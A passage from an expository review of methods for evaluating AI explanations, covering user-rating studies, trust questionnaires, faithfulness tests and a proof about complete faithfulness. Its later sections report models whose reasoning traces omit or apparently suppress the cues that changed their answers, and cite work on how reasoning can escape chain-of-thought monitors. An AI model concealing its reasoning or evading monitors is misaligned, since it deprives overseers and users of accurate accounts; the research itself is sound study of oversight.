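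In the final stage, 107 of the recipients rated the explanations on 14 statements, a positive one and its reversal for each aim. For trust, these were "helps me to trust the recommendation" and "does not seem credible". Someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other. Balog and Radlinski measured this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, an index of how well answers to related questions agree, with a maximum of 1. For two questions, alpha is essentially the Spearman–Brown formula with questions in place of raters, so the approximate correlation between the two can be calculated from it.

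| Aim | Cronbach's alpha | Implied correlation between the two statements |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Efficiency | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Effectiveness | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Satisfaction | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Transparency | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Trust | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Scrutability | 0.67 | 0.50 |

These figures somewhat overstate the consistency of the ratings, because Balog and Radlinski had already removed the 6% of raters who contradicted themselves most often. With those raters included, alpha was about 0.07 lower. Scrutability was the least consistent aim, perhaps because one of its two statements was about giving feedback on how well the recommender had understood the reader's preferences, while the other was about correcting the reasoning behind the recommendation.

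Ratings of all seven aims were at least moderately correlated with each other. Persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were strongly correlated, while scrutability and transparency were less correlated with these five and with each other. Noise in a measure weakens its correlations, but the noise in the scrutability ratings would lower their correlations by only about a tenth compared with those for effectiveness. The difference is therefore probably real, and researchers can't use a satisfaction score to measure scrutability.

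Users' ratings may not measure scrutability well. When people rated one film at a time, explanations written to expose the writer's assumptions about the reader scored 2.77 out of 4 for scrutability. A plain synopsis from a search engine, which contained no such assumptions to correct, scored 2.98. With about 30 ratings of each, this difference could easily be chance, but there is no evidence in the ratings that exposing the assumptions helped. People also gave higher scores on all seven aims when they liked the recommended film, so they were probably rating the film as well as the explanation.

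The survey's format also affected the ratings. When people rated three films and their explanations together, almost all the significant differences between explanations written for different aims disappeared. In both formats, a high scrutability score showed only that people believed they could correct a mistake, since none of them had to find one.

### Liking the less useful explanation

Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on the fat content of meals shows how much people's opinions can differ from their results. The figures below are for 183 people in the simulation task and 65 in the decision task, all of whom saw both photographs of similar meals and lists of ingredients.

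| Measure | Photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the simulation task, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the decision task, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Both experiments gave the same main results when repeated, so the extra trust in the ingredient lists in the decision task was a consistent mistake, not noise.

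A side-by-side comparison can be less noisy than separate ratings, because it doesn't depend on everyone using the scale in the same way. Buçinca and colleagues asked people in the decision task to choose between the two kinds of explanation as well as rate each one. The helpfulness ratings differed only slightly, and the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). In the direct comparison, 68% chose the ingredient lists as more helpful (p = 0.006). But people caught fewer errors with the ingredient lists, so the clearer result would have given a designer more confidence in the wrong format.

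*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared participants' opinions with their results on three tasks. People judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

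In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people judging beer reviews alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. The explanations barely changed overall accuracy on beer reviews, but on both beer reviews and logic questions they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice in both cases. On book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's errors there were easier to see, so people learned to be wary.

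None of the explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested made people significantly more accurate than the AI's confidence score alone, but participants liked some of them. The researchers prepared one set by hand, with a counter-argument whenever the AI was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the answer and its confidence score. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions.

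People can also mistake length for quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from older OpenAI and Google models and asked how likely each one was to be right. To test the effect of length, they gave 179 people a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (typically 24 to 34 words), or just a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

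People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score was how often they rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, and the evidence moderately favours no difference between the two. In another experiment, people who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59%, while the models' own confidence scores reached about 75% to 78% on the same measure.

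Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when its confidence was low. They kept only the responses in which the two already matched. People's estimates of how likely the model was to be right became more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. An experimenter who had measured only people's estimates would have overestimated how much the new wording helped.

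Some ratings of explanations follow their quality. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) studied image classifiers whose heat maps went wrong on blurred photographs. For a picture labelled "fish", such a map might highlight the man holding it. People rated corrected maps as more truthful and more helpful, and did better at the task with them. But anyone who recognises a fish can judge whether a map marks it. The map that highlighted the man showed what the original classifier had relied on in the blurred image, so people's ratings did not test faithfulness to that classifier.

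### Understanding that disappears after a test

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for it in users of a system that predicted whether borrowers would default. A table showed 16 loan requests, with colours marking how much each detail had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants explored the table, wrote down how they thought the model worked, and then predicted its output for new loans. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

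The researchers supervised 40 people by video call, while another 107 worked online without supervision.

| When people rated their understanding | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

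The explanations made the unsupervised group feel that they understood more, but by the end they rated their understanding lower, on average, than before they had seen any explanation. They answered an average of 2.66 of eight questions correctly, when guessing would give 1.86. The supervised group averaged 2.85, although they spent more than twice as long exploring the table.

After writing about the model, supervised participants rated their understanding lower, but the unsupervised group's ratings changed little. Taking the test did not lower either group's ratings, and the unsupervised group's ratings fell significantly only after they saw their results. Researchers running an online study therefore have to test people's understanding, because they can't rely on asking people to reflect before they rate it.

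A comprehension test should cover what an explanation leaves out as well as what it contains. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application and tells the applicant that it would have approved $60,000. She now knows one change that would have reversed the decision, but not whether the amount was the most important factor. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people four kinds of explanation, all faithful to the simple models they described. For each, participants judged one statement about information the explanation contained and one about information it left out.

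People understood feature-importance charts and maps of a model's decision boundary better than the other two kinds of explanation, but they were also more likely to read things into them that weren't there. People who did so were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. A researcher who tested people only on what the explanations contained would have ranked them by ease of reading and missed these mistakes. Checking whether the explanations were faithful would not have revealed the problem either, because they were.

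### What a trust score measures

Some researchers measure trust with a single question. Buçinca and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed with the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." Others use questionnaires with several statements. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) includes one for satisfaction, a related attitude, but warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed. The questionnaire's seven statements include that the explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail and seems complete. A bank employee could agree with all seven after reading a persuasive explanation of a wrongful refusal.

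A researcher who asks only one question can't tell how much of the answer is noise. Asking several lets the researcher check whether the answers agree, but agreement doesn't show that the questions measure the intended attitude. Showing that requires a longer process called validation. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) describes one from start to finish. The researchers wanted to measure how well people feel they can predict a system, and began with 60 candidate statements. Six experts judged whether each was relevant and clear. Next, 25 members of the public rephrased the remaining statements and explained their answers. Some said they felt neutral but chose 5 on a seven-point scale, so the researchers gave every point a verbal label.

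The researchers then showed 200 people one of five versions of an imaginary classifier, some of which were much easier to predict than others. People's scores differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of versions, and the gaps in the other four pairs were smaller to begin with. The final questionnaire had six statements and an alpha of 0.96. By the usual standards, these results are a successful validation.

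When Schuff and colleagues used the questionnaire with a working system, people were poor judges of how well they could predict it. Another 200 people studied 20 short restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled positive or negative, then predicted its labels for new ones. Their ratings of perceived predictability had almost no correlation with the number of correct predictions they made (r = 0.05). When the researchers added random noise to the program, people's predictions got worse, but they felt just as able to predict it. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, which they couldn't do with the imaginary classifier.

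The format of the explanation changed people's judgements but not how accurately they predicted the program. Coloured highlights and bar charts showed the same information about how much each word mattered. People who saw the highlights felt better able to predict the program than those who saw the bar charts, but trusted it less. A researcher could therefore have called either format better, depending on whether they asked people how well they could predict the program or how much they trusted it.

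The trust questionnaire in this study had an alpha of 0.78, which many researchers would accept. But by a stricter index, only an estimated 10% of the variation in total scores came from one attitude common to all the questions, so the average score is hard to interpret. When the researchers analysed all the measures together, higher trust was associated with worse predictions, and higher perceived predictability with better ones. Both findings are tentative because the two scores were correlated, and including correlated scores in one analysis can distort the estimates of their separate effects.

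Even with a perfect trust questionnaire, a designer would not know which score to aim for, because users should trust a model that is right 95% of the time more than one that is right 60% of the time. A good explanation would raise their trust in the first model and might lower it in the second. Researchers can test this by varying the quality of the system and checking whether users' trust changes with it.

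Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, measured trust through people's behaviour instead of a questionnaire. Participants predicted a student's final grade, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their own. Someone who first says 10, sees a prediction of 14 and changes to 12 has moved halfway towards the AI's answer. They treat this shift as a measure of trust, though strictly it measures reliance. Neither a large shift nor a high trust score is a good sign if the AI is wrong, so they also compared people's answers with the real grades. People became significantly more accurate after seeing a good AI's predictions but not after seeing a poor one's.

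### Careless participants and borrowed answers

Participants who ignore the task make results noisier. Many online participants barely look at explanations, and a simple attention check does not catch all of them. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 17 of 200 people from the simulation task and 11 of 113 from the decision task for failing questions such as "What color is the sky?" Someone can answer that correctly and still skip every explanation. In the study by Schuff and colleagues, 21.3% of the people who could try the program on their own sentences never did.

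Having people first do a short version of the task is a stronger check. Bansal and colleagues let people continue only if they labelled four of six practice reviews correctly, and later removed anyone who typically answered in under two seconds or always gave the same answer. For the reviews, 84% of participants got through. The logic test was harder. People had to answer two practice questions correctly, and only 35% passed and finished. Such a strict check removes careless people, but it also removes many careful people who find the task difficult, and a bank may employ people like them.

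Participants who let a language model do the task cause a different problem. In a 2021 study, Chromik and colleagues excluded one of 108 completed online sessions because a bot had probably written the text. That figure can't be used to estimate how common this is now. Language models have since become much more fluent, so researchers can no longer expect to recognise their answers by reading them.

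Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 60% to 66%, but a fifth of each group get their answers from a model that is right 90% of the time with or without the explanation. The group without the explanation will average 66%, and the group with it 70.8%. The researchers will overestimate people's ability to scrutinise and measure an improvement of 4.8 points instead of six. People who use the same model will also tend to give the same answers, so agreement between raters may rise. Repeating items won't identify these people, because a model can be as consistent as a careful person.

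Comparing participants' answers with those of several language models can reveal some of these cases. Supervision is a better safeguard, though it costs more. In the loan experiment, the researchers could supervise 50 of the 600 participants by video call and compare their results with those of the other 550. A large gap would be a warning, although supervised people also try harder, which could partly explain it.

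### Small samples and flexible analyses

Even with careful participants, a small study can detect only large effects. For several study sizes, the table shows the smallest difference between two groups, in standard deviations, that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. In the loan experiment, one standard deviation is 16 percentage points.

| Study | People per group | Smallest difference it can reliably detect | Equivalent in the loan experiment |
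|---|---|---|---|
| Shafti and colleagues | About 14 | 1.1 | 18 points |
| Schuff and colleagues, second study | 25 | 0.8 | 13 points |
| Balog and Radlinski | About 30 | 0.7 | 12 points |
| Bansal and colleagues | About 100 | 0.4 | 6 points |

Shafti and colleagues divided 167 people among 12 combinations of AI quality and explanation, with about 14 in each. These groups were too small to compare individual combinations reliably. They could learn more by pooling the groups, as they did when they compared the good AI with the poor one.

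A study needs fewer people if everyone sees both versions, because each person's two scores are compared with each other and it doesn't matter that some people give high scores to everything. The 65 people in the decision task by Buçinca and colleagues were enough to detect a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two scores. With separate groups, the study would have needed about 130 people for each explanation to detect the same difference. However, people who see both versions may carry over what they learned from the first to the second.

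Researchers' choices can also make chance differences look like real effects. Shafti and colleagues reported their results while they were still recruiting, which is harmless if the final number of participants is fixed. But if researchers test for a difference five times as the data come in and stop as soon as they find one, their chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Excluding participants can change results too, and it changed Balog and Radlinski's consistency figures by 0.07.

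Preregistration limits these choices. Before collecting data, researchers publish their main comparison, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people. Bansal and colleagues had not preregistered any hypotheses about how useful people would find the explanations, so they reported the usefulness ratings without testing them for significance. Other researchers can use the ratings to form a hypothesis for a new study.

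In the loan experiment, the researchers have already committed to comparing the sensitivity of the real-explanation and placebo groups. They should also preregister how long someone must spend on a file for their answer to count, and how closely someone's answers must match a language model's for them to be excluded. They can still collect trust ratings, but should preregister that these will not decide which explanation is better.

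## How an explanation's accuracy is checked without users

Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate, so researchers need other evidence. They can check whether the reasons Gemma 3 27B gave for refusing the loan are factually correct by comparing them with the application and other records. To find out whether the reasons are faithful to what led the model to refuse, they have to experiment on the model.

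### Checking the facts

A researcher can split an explanation into single statements and check each against a suitable source. If the explanation is about a loan application, the researcher can check the applicant's income against a payslip and recalculate the debt-to-income ratio. An income of $197,930 a year is $16,494 a month, so monthly debt payments of $2,045 would give the stated 12.4%. The claim that the applicant has poor financial priorities needs lending experts to judge it independently of each other, because their disagreements show how much of it is opinion.

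Even good answer keys contain mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) notes that about 6.7% of the answer labels are wrong in MMLU, a collection of exam questions that researchers use to test language models. The errors are concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics, where few researchers could spot them unaided.

True statements can also fail to support a conclusion. *C2-Faith* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens in a reasoning trace. A step may not follow from the earlier ones, or the trace may leave out steps needed to reach the conclusion. Language models judging these traces consistently rated incomplete ones too highly.

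People can miss the same fault. In *SpatialChain* (2026), six people and a language model scored reasoning about pictures. In 56 cases, the people gave high scores and the language model gave low ones. The reasoning in these cases had reached its answer without using the spatial relations listed in the benchmark, and the people had not seen that list. Both papers measure how well the reasoning fits the answer or the picture, which they call faithfulness. They do not measure whether the model that wrote the reasoning used it to reach its answer.

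*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) does concern the model itself, and it instructs a language-model rater not to confuse faithfulness with correctness. But a rater who reads only the trace and the answer can at best find contradictions between them, because the text alone is not evidence of what the model computed.

### Removing what the explanation names

If an explanation attributes the decision to the holiday, the most direct test is to remove the holiday from the application and run the model again. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a stress test for heat maps. Removing the highest-scoring parts of the input should change the decision, and removing the lowest-scoring parts should not.

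Researchers can also measure how much the output changes. Comprehensiveness is the change when they remove the highlighted parts, and sufficiency is how closely the output from those parts alone matches the original. An explanation that highlights the holiday does well on both measures if the model gives refusal a probability of 0.90 on the full application, 0.35 without the holiday and 0.80 with only the holiday.

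Passing the test shows that this decision depended on the sentence about the holiday. The model may still have used the sentence differently from how the explanation describes, for example by treating the word "vacation" as a sign of casual writing. The test also misses other influences, because researchers remove only what the explanation names.

An accurate explanation can also fail such a test. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. If an applicant has heavy debts and a poor payment record, and either is enough for a refusal, removing the debts changes nothing even though the model used them. Deleting text can also leave an application unlike any the model was trained on, which alone may change the output. Replacing the holiday with roof repairs is safer than leaving a blank.

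*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, FAX, that automates this test for written explanations. FAX explains the behaviour of an AI player in Crafter, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. A language model first drafts an explanation, which might say that the player made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX splits the draft into claims. To test the claim about iron, it removes the iron from the game and lets the player choose again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim.

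To score each finished explanation, a language model used it to make five predictions about what the player would do in altered versions of the game. The researchers then ran the player to see how many came true. Explanations that a language model wrote without any tests scored 0.14 out of 1 for these predictions, and 0.99 for fluency. The prediction score was 0.18 when the system only reflected on its draft, and 0.46 when it tested the claims.

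FAX had an advantage because it had already used the same kind of edit that the scoring relied on. An explanation could also score well if it contained only safe claims, since the predictions came from its text. But FAX's explanations were as informative as the best alternative's, so safe claims probably don't account for the improvement.

### Random models and models with known reasons

A heat map can look sensible without depending on the model. Researchers check for this by replacing the model's learned settings with random numbers and producing the map again. The randomised model has learned nothing, so a map of what it relies on should look different. If the map stays the same, it reflects the picture rather than the model. The control maps in the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues would fail this check because they highlighted whatever was visually striking. Kim and colleagues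 cite Adebayo and colleagues (2018) for the warning that explanation methods that only approximate a model may fail sanity checks.

Passing this check shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, so a map with its colours reversed would pass as easily as a correct one. The check is also little use for written explanations, because a language model with random settings produces gibberish, so its explanations always change.

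Researchers can learn more about an explanation's accuracy if they know the model's real reasons. They can know these for certain when the system follows hand-written rules, as Tutor3 did, but such systems are far simpler than a language model. Another option is to train a model towards a known preference. Kim and colleagues trained three models to play the game Crafter. One earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another earned it for holding many items, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. A good explanation of the third player's behaviour should mention that it avoids fights, a preference nobody could infer from general knowledge of the game.

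A method that misses such a strong preference is probably not faithful, but one that finds it may still fail on a model with hundreds of weaker influences. The researchers also know only what they rewarded, not what the player learned. The third player may have learned to avoid places where monsters gather, in which case an explanation that named those places would be right.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should test models that are supposedly interpretable by design as strictly as methods that explain a model's output afterwards. For example, some researchers treated attention, the weight that a network gives to each word, as a built-in explanation. Later studies questioned whether those weights faithfully reflected how the network reached its output.

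### Planting a cue

According to Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, most claims that reasoning traces are unfaithful come from tests with a planted cue. In such a test, a model first answers a multiple-choice question, perhaps with C. The researchers pick another option at random, such as A, and ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, its reasoning trace passes if it mentions the professor's influence on the answer.

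Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using six kinds of cue. A cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The lowest rate at which reasoning traces acknowledged the cue in these cases was 39.7%, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. When the cue was an answer the user suggested, traces acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

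A keyword search found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the cue and then suppress it. The answers may also have been too short to include such remarks. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

A pass is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can mention the professor in its trace without having relied on him. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as an admission. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), also by Young, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. One counted any mention of the cue as an admission, and the other two used different criteria. The overall admission rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and by up to 43.4 points for one kind of cue. The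 ranking of the models also depended on the classifier, so rates from two studies are hard to compare unless both used the same one.

A failure isn't conclusive either, because a model that is unsure of its answer may switch from C to A by chance. Its trace would then fail the test for omitting an influence that never existed.

### Predicting what the model will do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs. Their simulation task uses language models instead of people as the observers. They took 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the cases were real records and paired cases differed in at most two details.

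One of 18 models judges the first patient and explains its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, see that answer and a second patient, who may differ only in age. Each predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then compare both predictions with the model's actual answer. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

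score = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them:

(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 = 0.347

In 1,000 predictions, the predictors would make 275 errors without explanations and about 180 with them. The score is the percentage reduction in errors, in this case 34.7%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made predictions worse. All 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

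A positive score shows that the explanations helped, but not necessarily because they revealed the model's reasons. Without explanations, the predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. When its answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. Any text that made the first answer seem settled might have had some of this effect. Kim and colleagues raise a related concern about familiar datasets like these, where a language model can often guess the answer from general knowledge of the task.

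Mayne and colleagues addressed such doubts by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family, and then recalculating the score.

| Model family | Score with own explanations | Score with another family's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
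| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations did better than those from other families, so they probably contained something that an outsider could not infer from the question and the answer. But explanations from other families gave about nine tenths of the benefit, so the evidence that models know something special about themselves is a gain of two to four points, not 35. The other families' explanations may still have been correct, since models with similar training may decide for similar reasons.

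Some explanations were also much worse than the average. For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers exchanged the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Averaged over all the models, the score was 6.0% for moral dilemmas and 42.8% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations of moral choices made predictions markedly worse, with a score of −30.4%.

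An accurate explanation can still score low if the model gives different answers to the same question, because nobody can perfectly predict such a model. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, and Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%.

### Useful explanations that leave things out

Models whose explanations help predict their behaviour may still often fail to mention a cue that changed their answer, because the two tests cover different cases. Mayne and colleagues average over ordinary changes of the kind explanations mention, such as a patient's age or cholesterol. Young counts only cases in which a planted cue changed the answer. In the loan study, formal wording raised Gemma 3 27B's approval rate only slightly, so an explanation about income and debt could predict most of its decisions correctly and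 still omit the effect of tone. A prediction test would not expose the omission unless the researchers varied the tone.

Zaman and Srivastava add that leaving out an influence is different from misdescribing one, since any trace has to compress a computation spread across a whole network. In their own cue tests on three small models, traces failed at least 80% of the time. They then ran other tests on the failed traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In another, they made the model unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half the traces they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

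They also measured how much of the cue's effect passed through the trace. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the suggested answer when the model receives question x and trace c. Adding the cue turns the question into x′, and the model then writes a different trace, c′. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the cue while keeping the old trace, and the indirect effect by keeping the original question and supplying the new trace. With the professor cue, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three small models, even though the traces did not mention the professor, so these traces were not just explanations made up afterwards.

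This is good evidence that the traces matter, but they could still mislead the bank employee. If casual wording shapes a trace that mentions only the holiday, she will read the wrong reason.

Zaman and Srivastava's evidence from repeated sampling is weaker. They generated many traces per question and checked whether at least one mentioned the cue. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor cue, the chance of finding a mention rose to almost 90% with 16 traces, but for the two subtler cues it hardly rose in the small models. They attribute many omissions of the professor to incompleteness. But they used a language model to search for mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. If it wrongly reported a mention in one trace out of ten, it would wrongly report at least one in a set of 16 about 81% of the time. Users also normally see only one trace.

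An incomplete trace can still warn of a problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes watching traces for misbehaviour as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written traces with reasoning in a model's internal states. A monitor's ability to detect reliance on a cue depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on which kind of reasoning the model used.

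Reasoning traces may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some kinds of training also give models more control over what their traces contain. The researchers call both findings imperfect indicators, but expect traces to become harder to monitor.

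### Can people judge faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who don't know how the model works can only judge whether its explanation seems reasonable, which is plausibility. They object to reference explanations written by people for the same reason. Suppose the model misread an income and its explanation gave the wrong figure. An expert's reference explanation would give the right one, so a researcher who compared the two would mark down the model's explanation even though it faithfully reported the figure the model used.

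This argument holds for people who only read explanations. Someone who has edited the application and rerun the model has evidence about what affects its output, as Arcuschin and colleagues did for tone.

People can also take part in a test of faithfulness without judging the explanation. In the husky experiment, participants' predictions were scored against the classifier's answers, and their opinions of the heat maps did not affect the score. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this in principle, since they list human simulation among the existing ways of testing faithfulness.

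In the version of the test they describe, people see an input together with its explanation. Their own imagined system, which highlights words when its answer is right and punctuation when it is wrong, shows a flaw in this version. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who knows the right answer could predict the system's answer perfectly by choosing the right answer after seeing words and the opposite after seeing punctuation. The highlights would pass the test without describing anything the model did. Colin and colleagues avoided this flaw by hiding the explanations and asking about new inputs.

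### A proof about complete faithfulness

These tests find explanations that are faithful to some degree. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an explanation cannot be both completely faithful and interpretable if the AI performs well in a complex environment.

They define each condition mathematically. In the formulas, X is an input and Y is the right response.

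- **Complexity of the environment:** C(Y | X) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the response from the input, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- **Performance:** Q(Y | X) is the probability that the AI gives the right response. A good AI has a low average −log Q(Y | X).
- **Interpretability:** The explanation has to be short, because people can read and remember only so much. Its length is n characters of up to L bits each.
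- **Complete faithfulness:** A fixed program can use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible response, to any precision.

The theorem states that, on average,

−log Q(Y | X) + L·n + 2 log(L·n + 1) ≥ C(Y | X) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the response.

A completely faithful explanation has to be long when the right responses are complex and the AI gives them high probability. Anyone with such an explanation can recalculate the AI's probabilities and use them to compress the right response into a code, which is short if the AI gives that response a high probability. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the response. A complex response has no short program, so if the code is short, the explanation must be long.

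Suppose the shortest programs average 10,000 bits and the AI's probabilities allow a code of 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation would need the difference of 8,000 bits, which is about 1,140 characters at seven bits each, or less than a page.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that most applications will have to do without complete faithfulness, but their inequality supports this less strongly than they suggest. A program can always produce a response by containing a copy of it, so C(Y | X) is never much greater than the length of the response. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the response, and it sets almost no minimum length for explaining a loan decision, which is a single yes or no.

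They also point out that a small model with seven billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits even at eight bits per parameter, while someone reading day and night would get through about four billion bits in a year. The model's parameters and code are a completely faithful explanation that nobody could read, but this doesn't rule out a shorter faithful explanation.

The proof has other limits. Nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment, so the claim that it is high enough to matter is a hypothesis, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. They also set no limit on how long the program may take to work out the probabilities. Their definition of faithfulness covers only what the AI does, so two models that always gave the same responses for different reasons could share one completely faithful explanation, unless researchers counted the models' internal states as part of the response.

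Suzuki and Wang leave open how long an explanation must be if it only has to be partly faithful. A bank that wants to know whether tone affects its refusals needs an explanation that is faithful about tone, and the proof does not rule out such an explanation.

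## What happens when users are shown inaccurate explanations

Researchers can also deliberately make an explanation inaccurate and see how users respond. In some experiments users rejected right answers, and in others they accepted wrong ones. The results are hard to compare because some researchers made explanations that misrepresented how the AI reached its answer, while others made explanations that were factually wrong. Several also changed how convincing the explanations looked.

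### Explanations borrowed from another question

*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 160 online workers answered 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. An AI suggested an answer to each question and was right on 16. Its explanations marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions, objects and places the AI had detected there. One group saw these explanations, another saw only the AI's answers, and a third worked without the AI. A fourth group saw explanations with low "veracity", the researchers' word for faithfulness.

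People with the real explanations made fewer errors than any other group. People with low-veracity explanations made the most, even more than those who worked without the AI. The low-veracity group also agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only its answers, although the answers were the same.

The researchers made the low-veracity explanations by taking real explanations from other questions and checking that none happened to be helpful. Someone asked about the orange might see a marked stretch of video in which the cook washes a pan, with scores for "wash" and "pan". Unlike a placebo explanation, which has no details to check, this one has details that anyone can see don't fit the question. It also directs people to the wrong part of the video. The experiment changed faithfulness, plausibility and verifiability together, so it can't show that unfaithfulness caused the errors.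 An unfaithful explanation that pointed to the right moment might have done no harm.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that poor explanations made people mistrust the AI. They may be right, but the AI was usually correct, so people who made more mistakes for any reason would also have disagreed with it more. The groups' estimates of the AI's accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants had seen the correct answer after every question, so they could judge the AI by its record. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people who saw nonsensical explanations did underestimate an image classifier's accuracy.

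### A recommender that kept citing loudness

An explanation can answer the user's question without describing the system faithfully. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) built a music recommender that chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests on features such as tempo and energy. Some participants received sheets showing a sample of these trees. For others, the researchers trained a single test to imitate all 100 trees and presented it as the reason for each song. They call this low soundness, meaning that the parts of the explanation do not describe the system truthfully. They separately varied completeness, or how much of the system the explanation covers.

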